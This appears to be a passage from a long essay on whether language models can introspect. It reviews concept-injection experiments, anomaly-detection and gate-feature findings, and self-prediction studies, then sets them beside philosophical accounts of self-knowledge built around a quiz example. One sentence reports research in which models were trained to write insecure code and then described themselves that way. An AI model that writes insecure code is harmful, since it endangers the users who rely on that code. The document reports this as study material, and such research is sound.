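An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small models with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections made "yes" more likely for these questions too. This general shift explained the whole increase in "yes" answers to the question about injected thoughts, so these models' reports relied on neither a self-signal nor a self-model.

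The explanation doesn't extend to every model. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. He also tried random directions, which were much less effective. Even at four times the usual injection strength, they led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The overall size of the disturbance therefore can't be all that matters, which counts against the simple size detector.

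### Something unusual or something injected?

Even if a model detects injections without a bias towards "yes", it may detect only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. One would expect this pattern if the signal indicated only that an anomaly was present.

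Singh and colleagues asked whether the anomaly has to be an injection. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and must mention it constantly. When the only available answers were "injection" and "nothing", Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 10.9 per cent of trials that had one, 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials and no ordinary trials. The two-answer test is a little unfair, because the researchers had done something to the model on the gaslight trials and "injection" was the closer answer.

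A version with three answers removes this problem. In one form of the test, Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answer "nothing" | Answer "injection" | Answer "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model often detected that something had happened, but it was nearly as likely to attribute this to the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity and are not evidence that it monitors its activations.

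A single anomaly signal fits these figures fairly well. When the model reported any interference, it chose "injection" 34 per cent of the time on ordinary trials, 38 per cent on gaslight trials and 52 per cent on injection trials. A signal with two cut-offs could produce roughly this pattern if the model answered "prompt manipulation" when the signal was moderate and "injection" when it was strong. But the rates varied a lot between concepts, so the differences between these percentages may not mean much.

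A model that confuses the two causes may still have information about itself, just as someone can know that they are anxious without knowing whether the cause is coffee or bad news. Singh and colleagues accept this and add that a model could pass their test without second-order computation, for instance by learning the typical signature of an injection. The gaslight test is therefore good evidence about what the signal responds to, but it can't establish whether the signal is about the model.

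A more deflationary reading is that the signal is about the text. If an injection makes bread seem relevant, a prompt that never mentions bread becomes surprising. Macar and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald found evidence for such a mechanism, but that it explained only some of the detections. In the detections it explains, the model has something like a prediction error about what it is reading, so the dispute over the content of prediction errors applies again.

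### Owning or disowning an output

Lindsey also tested whether models use information about their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he injected the "bread" direction into its activations before the word appeared, it often called the word intentional and gave a reason for it.

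This looks like a comparison between an output and the state that came before it, which would be a use for a self-signal. But an injection could also make the word seem to fit the conversation, which would make the model less likely to call it an accident. The ability was strongest when Lindsey injected at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for reporting injected thoughts. These reports, like the monkeys' bets on their memories, probably don't all depend on one central signal.

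### Many detectors and a default answer

If one quantity drives the reports, researchers should be able to find it. Macar and colleagues first tested whether detection in Gemma-3-27B depends on a single direction, so that an injection is detected if it pushes the activations far enough along it. For any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A point in opposite directions, so at most one of them could push the activations that way. Yet both led the model to report an injection in 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, so a single direction may contribute to detection but can't be the whole mechanism.

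They then looked for features, which are recurring patterns of activity within the network, and traced a two-stage process. Soon after the injection, a very large number of features each respond to a change in a particular direction. Many of them represent ordinary subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite. Together they suppress a smaller group of "gate" features in later layers. The gates promote the answer "No", so the model's output denies an injection unless something suppresses the gates.

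The gates are most active without an injection and become less active as an injection in any direction grows stronger. When Macar and colleagues returned the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into trials without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1 per cent of the time. When they told the model that there was an injection, resetting the gates had much less effect on whether it could name the concept.

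The gates are a good candidate for an explicit self-signal because they carry a distinct state that later layers use. Producing that state takes a large network, but most of what Macar and colleagues could identify in it concerns the world or ordinary features of language. Nothing they describe represents how the model's own processing works. The signal may therefore depend on many other representations but not on a self-model.

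### Finding the place as well as the change

An anomaly signal with no other information couldn't show where the anomaly was. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or did nothing, and asked for the label or "none". A bias towards "yes" couldn't help a model choose among ten labels, and guessing among them would give the right one 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, the results were:

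| Model | Correct label after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because Zou and colleagues kept the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. Llama also made many false alarms. Still, accuracy fell below chance when the researchers injected random directions of the same size. It also stayed low when they wrote the concept's name in the list instead of injecting it, so the models weren't just detecting an odd word.

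Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether a model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. The researchers separated these roles by combining activity from two trials with injections in different places. The model usually named the position that the later heads selected, but it tended to answer "none" if the middle-layer heads behaved as they do without an injection.

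Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing whole layers of attention heads hardly affected detection. The two studies used different models, and a task that asks for a position naturally depends more on heads that carry information between positions. It is too early to treat either account as the general mechanism. How far such findings apply also depends on which representations a model can put into words, which Zou and colleagues say Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have investigated.

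The later heads link the signal to a place, much as timing and wiring link a prediction error to its estimate, but the model can report this link. A signal and a pointer are still much less than a self-model, since neither would let the model predict the effect of an injection it had never undergone. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if it is a form of anomaly detection, provided the report doesn't simply translate the change into words. Singh and colleagues use a stricter standard, and most of the disagreement comes from this difference.

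### What one vector can and can't show

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that improved Gemma-3-27B's reports when they added it to one layer on every trial. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points for 100 concepts that they had not used in training, and it produced no false alarms. The rate at which the model both reported an injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

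The ability to report an injection can't consist of this vector alone, because the vector was the same on every trial, with or without an injection. Something else in the network must have carried the information about which trials had one. The vector can still improve detection by helping existing evidence reach the threshold for a report. Suppose a model reports an injection when e + b is greater than 3, where e is the evidence of an injection and b is the vector's contribution. If e is 2 after an injection and 0 otherwise, the model reports nothing when b is 0. When b is 1.5, the sum is 3.5 after an injection and 1.5 without one, so the model detects every injection and makes no false alarms.

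Macar and colleagues interpret their result this way. The vector helped detection even when the injection came at a later layer than the vector, and the layers that mattered most for detection stayed much the same. Even if a single vector can switch detection on, the mechanism behind it may have many parts.

The argument is different for a report about a lasting trait. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. The models then produced descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure". This answer is the same on every occasion, so a constant vector could in principle trigger it. Even then, later layers would have to turn the vector into a sentence that connects code, insecurity and "I". If the same vector also made the model describe everyone else's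 code as insecure, it would represent insecure code in general rather than a fact about the model.

### Training a model to detect injections

If a signal's content depends on its function, it matters how the detector developed. Lindsey notes that concept injection is unlike anything models encounter in ordinary training. Macar and colleagues studied OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, and found that reliable detection first appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs on any subject produced the effect. The resulting signal therefore probably didn't develop to indicate injections.

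Macar and colleagues describe a different case, a model that Rivera and Africa trained to detect injections. It detected up to 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. As the vectors for different concepts passed through the model's layers, they gradually turned towards one shared direction. In an example from *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a smaller trained model, DeepSeek-7B, correctly named "volcano" as an injected thought, although its training had not included that concept.

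The shared direction is more plausibly about the model's own activations than Gemma's gates are, because training shaped it to accompany injections. Singh and colleagues exclude trained models because training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. That is sensible when testing for general introspection, but a signal that training has fitted to one kind of internal change would still be a self-signal.

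### Do models know their own probabilities?

A self-model should help a system predict its own behaviour. Song and colleagues tested this with grammar, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence. If S₁ is "The keys are on the table" and S₂ is "The keys is on the table", the model's own preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Researchers can calculate this directly, then ask the model which sentence is better English and compare the two.

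A match between a model's answers and its probabilities wouldn't show introspection, since any model that has learned English will prefer S₁ in both. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models, including near twins that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched its twin's.

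In one study, researchers tested 21 open models, with up to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on 294 pairs of sentences over which the models disagreed to some extent. Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. An experiment on predicting words gave the same result. The models were accurate both when asked directly and when judged by their probabilities, so they had understood the question. They seem to have answered it by considering the sentences, much as a person can say whether a sentence sounds right without consulting a theory of their own mind.

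Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reached the opposite conclusion about a model's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible output. In some of their Introspect-Bench tests, a model has to predict a particular word of its own answer or work out which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave. In another, a model gives clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model has to guess it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

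The comparison lacks the nearly identical models that Song and colleagues used. A model differs from the others in its training and tendencies, so it may predict itself well only because it would approach the same question in the same way. To predict the third word of its answer, for instance, a model could work out the beginning of the answer internally and report the third word. Singh and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Binder and colleagues, in which trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Such self-simulation provides privileged access without requiring a representation of how the model works.

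The most interesting task concerns ethical dilemmas. Naphade and colleagues compared the choices a model made after reasoning step by step with its immediate choices and with its immediate predictions of what it would choose. They measured the gap between two sets of probabilities by

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

which is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose a model chooses an option 90 per cent of the time after reasoning but only 60 per cent of the time at once. If it predicts 80 per cent, the gap (using natural logarithms) falls from 0.23 to 0.04. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer in this way to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

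Naphade and colleagues then examined how asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction had changed its processing. Its attention spread over more of the prompt, and transferring this pattern to an immediate choice accounted for 23.9 per cent of the shift in its answer. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model predicted its own choice partly through more careful first-order reasoning, about the dilemma rather than about itself.

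### Reporting which belief is winning

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models monitor their beliefs. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions along with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. As a model reasoned, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from its activations, and sorted the results into low, medium and high. They then showed the model 30 labelled examples, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new ones.

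The models labelled 42 to 54 per cent of the factual questions correctly, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Changes inside the network also affected their labels. When the researchers injected a state representing the false answer into Gemma, it labelled that answer "high" in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent.

Singh and colleagues showed that predicting the labels doesn't require access to a belief. They trained a simple classifier on the network's initial representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them together. It got 50 to 57 per cent correct, slightly better than the language models. Cues to the labels were therefore available in the input, perhaps because some names are much more common than others. This doesn't show that the language models used the same cues, since the classifier had 450 examples to learn from and they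 had only 30.

This objection does not undermine the injection result, but the result is hard to interpret. It shows that the labels depend on internal states, as any answer from the network does. If injecting "terrible" changed the rating in a model's film review, we would not conclude that the model had been monitoring its opinion of the film.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The best candidate for a self-model comes from work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between holiday homes. For each person, they drew five random weights that set how much each feature of the options counted. The training data included thousands of choices that followed from these weights, but not the weights themselves.

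When asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Untrained versions of the models couldn't guess the weights, so common sense about what people like doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people who weren't included in that further training.

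Five weights form a structure with separate parts, and anyone who knew them could predict choices between new options. But the models may have stored a description of their preferences during training and retrieved it when asked, without monitoring how they were choosing. An experiment could test this by altering the activations to change one of the five weights temporarily. A report that came from monitoring the choice should change too, while a stored description would stay the same and be wrong.

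## Is a reliable self-signal enough for self-knowledge?

The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could report the weights behind their choices fairly accurately. But accuracy may not be enough for self-knowledge, because a speaker can be right about herself without having any idea why. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters.

Suppose Ruth answers 100 quiz questions and says "I'm sure" whenever a certain signal in her brain is high. The signal is high for 60 questions, and she gets 54 of them (90 per cent) right. She gets only 22 of the other 40 (55 per cent) right. But she can't say what would make the signal wrong. Familiar wording also raises it. This happens with 15 of the 60 questions, and she gets only 9 of those right. She answers the other 45 correctly.

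Ruth's words could mean that she has a certain feeling, that her answer is probably right, or that she firmly believes, say, that Lima is the capital of Peru. Accounts of people like her disagree partly because they focus on different meanings.

### Why a report may need other knowledge

Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, argued that no one can know even a simple fact by observation without also knowing many other things. Suppose someone has been trained to say "This is green" when, and only when, she is looking at something green in normal light. On what Sellars calls the "thermometer view", this tendency would be enough for her words to express knowledge.

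Sellars thinks a reliable signal is not enough. When an observer reports "This is green", her report has a kind of authority, because a listener can infer from it that something green is there. But she must also recognise that authority, which means knowing that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions. She therefore needs the concepts of making a report and of standard conditions as well as the concept of green. Sellars concludes that a person can have the concept of green only as part of "a whole battery of concepts". Brandom, who later developed this account, compares the observer with a parrot that makes the right noise whenever something red is present. The parrot also responds reliably, but on Sellars's account it does not understand, as she does, what the response is a reason to believe.

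Sellars was writing about colours, but his argument extends easily to "I'm sure". He would grant that Ruth's words have authority, since anyone who has seen her score can infer that her answer is probably right. But he would deny that they express knowledge until she recognises that authority herself. Keeping score would give her part of this recognition. If she learned that she had been right 54 times out of 60, she would know that her reports were a reliable sign, but not in what conditions.

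One objection is that the requirement leads to a regress. To know that her reports are reliable, Ruth needs evidence from earlier occasions, and knowing what happened on those occasions would seem to require even earlier evidence. Sellars replies that she only has to remember now that she said "I'm sure" on those occasions and was right. Her reports did not have to express knowledge at the time. Ruth could say "I'm sure" for years out of habit, and her reports would begin to express knowledge once she could cite her record, even though the gauge hadn't changed.

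But Ruth's confidence in her memory of that record might depend on the same gauge. Sellars answers that empirical knowledge is a "self-correcting enterprise", in which we can question any claim but not all of them at once. Ruth could check her memory against a written score, and the score against a friend's. Someone with only one signal has nothing to check it against. This seems to be the best reason to want a network, because it holds whatever we mean by "knowledge".

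Gareth Evans gave a different argument for a network, based on what it takes to have a thought. According to the generality constraint in his book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), someone who can think that *a* is F, and who also has the ideas of *b* and of being G, must be able to think that *b* is F and that *a* is G. So if Ruth is thinking that she is sure, she must also be able to think that her brother is sure, or that she was unsure yesterday. If she can't, she is using "I'm sure" as a signal with no parts, much like the sound of a smoke alarm.

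Ruth could easily satisfy this constraint. Many adults understand what it means for other people to be sure without knowing what causes them to be sure themselves. Evans's argument therefore requires a network of concepts but not a self-model. Sellars's argument requires slightly more, because Ruth must know something about when her reports are reliable, though she still wouldn't need to know how the gauge works.

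### In defence of the thermometer

The thermometer view also has defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. According to the same entry, in his 1973 analysis, a belief that a person has not inferred from other beliefs counts as knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth under the laws of nature. The believer doesn't have to know that the belief has these properties.

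Ruth's 90 per cent is not a guarantee, but she made no mistakes when the gauge was high and the wording was unfamiliar. If that combination guarantees a right answer, on Armstrong's view she knows she is right on those 45 questions, even though she can't tell them apart from the other 15.

Alvin Goldman set a lower standard in 1979, for justified belief rather than knowledge. He held that a belief is justified if the process that produces it yields mostly true beliefs. He left the threshold vague, but a process that is right 90 per cent of the time would probably pass. The difficulty is deciding which process to assess. "Going by the gauge" is right 90 per cent of the time, but "going by the gauge when the wording is familiar" is right only 60 per cent of the time, which makes Ruth's belief on one of those questions much harder to justify. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts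 this "generality problem" among the main challenges to reliabilism, the view that justification depends on reliability.

Reliability can also depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Beddor describes a condition on knowledge that Robert Nozick called sensitivity. Ruth's belief that her answer was right is sensitive if she wouldn't have held it had the answer been wrong. If the gauge was high because the answer came back quickly, and a wrong answer would have come back slowly, her belief is sensitive. If the gauge was high because of the wording, it would have been high even for a wrong answer, so her belief isn't sensitive even when it is true. Ruth can't tell which of these happened, but on Nozick's view she doesn't need to.

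Critics say that this lets in beliefs that are no better than hunches. In a case by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants in a man named Truetemp a very accurate thermometer and a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking. The process is reliable, but many people feel that his belief isn't justified. Laurence BonJour made a similar argument about Norman, a clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is clairvoyant. If Norman believes that he has this power, he believes it for no reason. If he doesn't, the beliefs it gives him are unfounded hunches from his own point of view. The same dilemma seems to apply to Ruth if she has never kept score.

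Ruth differs from Truetemp in two ways that help her. Truetemp has good reason to doubt his thought, since people can't normally tell the temperature to a fraction of a degree, but Ruth has no similar reason, because it is normal for people to be right more often when they feel sure. Their gauges also have different histories. Jack Lyons proposes that a belief not inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. An implant fails this test, but a feeling of confidence that developed in childhood would probably pass.

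Not every reliabilist reply separates the two cases. On one version, a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable whenever conditions let it fulfil its function. This makes Ruth's beliefs justified, but Beddor points out that it also justifies Truetemp's, because the surgeon designed his implant to track the temperature. On another version, ordinary people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of good and bad processes. Remembering is on the good list and guessing is on the bad one, so the verdict on Ruth could depend on whether we say she remembers the answers or goes with her gut.

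Reliabilists can therefore grant Ruth justified beliefs, and perhaps knowledge, about which of her answers are right without granting that she knows her gauge is reliable. That is a separate belief, which she may not hold.

### Guidance without concepts

A defender of the gauge can also accept Evans's constraint but apply it only to concepts. Shea's argument about prediction errors already allowed a signal to be about the system even if the system has no concept of itself. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea gives such signals a part in reasoning. He starts with the philosopher Paul Boghossian's example of a man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, concludes that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow. In ordinary reasoning, the conclusion does seem to follow, and Shea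 asks what makes the difference.

It can't simply be a belief that the conclusion follows from the premises. That belief would be a further premise, and the thinker would then have to see that the conclusion followed from the enlarged set, and so on without end. Boghossian avoids the regress by making the belief tacit, so it stays in the background unless someone challenges the thinker. Shea objects that a tacit belief would not explain why the two cases feel different at the time. It would also require concepts that young children and animals may lack.

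Shea suggests that the difference is a feeling of reliability attached to the step from one thought to the next. A thinker can use it to tell good steps from bad ones without examining each one, and a feeling of uncertainty makes her more likely to stop and reflect. The evidence is indirect, since Shea argues mainly from feelings that psychologists have found in perception and memory. People can have the feeling even when an inference is invalid.

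The regress argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that Ruth must justify each signal before she relies on it, because at some point she has to rely on a signal that she hasn't assessed. But it doesn't follow that the signal gives her knowledge. Shea himself calls the feeling "relatively crude" and accepts that reflection is epistemically more powerful.

### From a feeling to "I'm sure"

Proust's *How does metacognition work?* explains how a gauge like Ruth's could work without access to what she is thinking. Searching for a name produces brain activity that varies in how quickly it starts, how strong it is and how coherent it is. Activity that remains incoherent predicts failure. On Proust's view, the brain uses these features to predict whether the search will succeed, then adjusts its thresholds according to how such predictions have turned out. The result is a feeling rather than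 a judgement because feelings vary in strength and can guide action flexibly.

Proust would say that Ruth evaluates her own thinking without needing the concept of belief. But Proust warns that people fall into illusions when they rely on feelings to judge things those feelings can't predict, as Ruth does when wording is familiar. Proust thinks people need some way to identify the tasks and contexts in which their feelings mislead them, and Ruth doesn't have one.

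In reply to a comment on her essay, Proust says that darkness isn't metacognitive, even though it shows us that we can't see well. She says a feeling of squinting could be, if it were a person's only sign that her vision was inadequate. A signal qualifies if its function is to adjust thinking or perception to the quality of the information. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light doesn't qualify, because its function is to protect the eye. Ruth's gauge qualifies if its function is to indicate how good her answers are, rather than, for instance, how pleasant the quiz is.

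Langland-Hassan objects to Proust's claim that these feelings represent only neural features of the process. Proust's model describes a computation that a system with different hardware could also carry out. That system's neural features would be different, but the computation would evaluate the same quantities. Langland-Hassan therefore thinks it more natural to say that the later stage represents the content of the states it evaluates. If he is right, Proust's account is closer to Shea's than she intends.

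Carruthers is more interested in how people know their own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. Proust reports that, on his theory, people have access to their own sensory and emotional states but have to infer their attitudes, using the same mindreading capacities they use on others. He would grant that Ruth has access to her feeling but deny that she can know from the feeling alone that she firmly believes Lima is the capital of Peru. That conclusion is an interpretation, and a friend who saw her answer without hesitating might also reach it. The theory fits Nicholson and colleagues' finding that people who were better at mindreading were also better at judging their confidence. It is compatible with a gauge, since Carruthers and Williams themselves defend model-free signals.

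Some philosophers think we can often skip the interpretation. Evans observed that to find out whether he believed there would be a third world war, he only had to consider whether there would be one. *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions* (Arango-Muñoz, 2014) presents Jérôme Dokic's argument that this method has limits. Ruth can tell whether she believes that Lima is the capital of Peru by thinking about Peru. But if someone asks whether she knows what the capital is, she may be able to say "yes" before any city comes to mind. That answer can't come from a fact about Peru, and the obvious source is a feeling of knowing. Langland-Hassan finds a similar gap where people know that they have no opinion, since no fact about the weather in San Francisco implies that I have no idea whether it is raining there.

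In these cases, a self-signal provides something that thinking about the world does not. But a feeling is very different from the judgement "I know the answer". Dokic compares the feeling to a water diviner's bodily sensations, which happen to correlate with underground water. Arango-Muñoz points out that bodily sensations occur in many situations and have many possible interpretations, so something has to interpret them. He therefore proposes a low level, where monitoring mechanisms produce feelings from simple cues, and a high level, where mindreading uses the context to interpret those feelings and produce beliefs about oneself.

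He describes the two results as rules for responding to a feeling of knowing, although he regards this as a rough metaphor. The rule for action is to try to remember, and the rule for belief is to believe that you can remember. The first is a good rule if it leads to successful mental actions, and the second if it leads to true beliefs about oneself. Each can operate without the other. A monkey may be able to follow the rule for action without being able to form the belief, and someone rushing out of the house may believe that she is forgetting something and do nothing about it.

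On this account, Ruth has self-knowledge if she follows the rule for belief and the beliefs it gives her are reliable. She can still be wrong about herself, which Arango-Muñoz sees as an advantage of his theory because people do misreport their mental states. But a parrot that said "I'm sure" whenever its own gauge was high would appear to follow the same rule. Ruth differs from the parrot because she forms a belief using the concept of being sure, so the account needs something like Evans's constraint to explain what having that concept involves. The account resembles Proust's view of how feelings guide thinking and Carruthers's view of how people come to describe themselves.

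### Confidence for other people

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, ask why people have reportable metacognition at all when unconscious signals already regulate so much thinking. In their account, System 1 metacognition works automatically within one person or animal, for instance by giving more weight to a more reliable sense. System 2 metacognition is slower, depends on working memory and is "explicit", meaning conscious. They propose that this second kind serves to coordinate people. My brain can learn to use any signal in my own head, but it has no direct access to the signals in yours, so we have to report them to each other.

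On this account, System 2 metacognition does three jobs. It makes signals available for report, as when Ruth says "I'm sure". It works out what a signal means for action, such as whether to try harder or give someone's opinion less weight. It also infers a person's reliability from several weaker cues when no single signal indicates it directly. Ruth does only part of the second job, because she can bet on an answer when the gauge is high but can't tell when to discount the gauge. She does none of the third, because the gauge is her only cue.

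Her reports may still be useful to others. Shea and colleagues note that people are wildly wrong about what information they use to catch a ball, but can still play better together by sharing information about how well they are doing. Experiments on joint perception also show that pairs make better decisions when they communicate their confidence. They appear to share a summary, z, which is the strength of the internal signal divided by its noise.

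Suppose Ruth and her partner Sam watch the same dots, which drift right (+1) or left (−1) with equal odds. Ruth's sample is 2 and her noise is 2, so her z is 1 in favour of right. Sam's sample is −0.8 and his noise is 1, so his z is 0.8 in favour of left. If they shared only their answers, they would be tied. If they compare z, they choose right. But if their noise is independent, the best rule is to divide each sample by the square of its noise:

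Ruth, for right: 2 / 2² = 0.5

Sam, for left: 0.8 / 1² = 0.8

They should therefore choose left, which has a probability of about 0.65. Shea and colleagues leave open whether people can share confidence in a format like this. If Ruth can share only z, someone has to know that her noise is twice Sam's, but that person can be Sam. Other people may therefore have some of the knowledge that makes a self-signal useful. Mock jurors use such knowledge when they consider both how confident a witness is and how well that confidence has matched the witness's accuracy.

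Discussion can also improve how people use the signal over time. If a teammate noticed that Ruth was overconfident about familiar questions, he could tell her, and she could start to discount her feeling about them. Shea and colleagues suggest that, in this way, groups develop and pass on theories of how to think. One example is the advice to go through farm animals and then pets when you run out of animals to name.

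They admit that the evidence for their hypothesis is limited. The hypothesis predicts that stopping people from communicating their confidence should harm performance on new joint tasks in a way that stopping them from communicating about the task itself does not. They also suggest a test for animals. An animal with system 2 metacognition should be able to learn that betting is rewarded after decisions that are probably wrong and not after decisions that are probably right. However, reversing a single weight would be enough to pass this test, as it was for the people who learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, so success would not show that the animal had worked out what its confidence meant.

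The evidence is also more relevant to what reportable confidence does now than to why it evolved. Shea and colleagues' claim that it helps people coordinate is easy to accept. They also make the bolder claim that it evolved for that purpose, and that using it to guide one's own thinking came later as a side effect. If it evolved genetically, they would expect the ability to appear early in life, without teaching, and to vary little between cultures.

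### Facts, words and what Ruth should do

Sellars and Armstrong could agree about how Ruth's gauge works, how often she is right and what she can explain, and still disagree about whether she knows that her answer is right. This dispute is largely about the word "knowledge", and most of it disappears if we say instead that Ruth's reports track her accuracy but she can't vouch for them. A quiz partner who has seen her score needs only reports that track her accuracy. A court would also want someone to vouch for them, though an expert could do that in her place. The earlier disagreement over what counts as "metacognition" is also partly about the meaning of a word.

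Other disputes are about facts. Carruthers and Arango-Muñoz both hold that a person needs mindreading to get from a feeling to a belief about her own mind. They would be wrong if people who couldn't attribute mental states to anyone else could still form accurate beliefs about their own. The dispute between Carruthers and Proust over why animals decline hard trials is factual too.

BonJour's charge that it is irrational to rely on an unexplained signal belongs in neither group, because it concerns what Ruth ought to do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a skipped question scores 0. Answering is then worth an average of 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points when the gauge is high and 0.55 − 2 × 0.45 = −0.35 points when it is low. Ruth does well to answer when she feels sure and skip the rest, whether or not she can explain why, so the charge seems too harsh for this quiz.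 In a quiz with only familiar wording, answering when the gauge was high would be worth 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 points on average, so the same policy would lose her points. If someone had warned her about the wording and she still went by the gauge, BonJour's charge would be fair.
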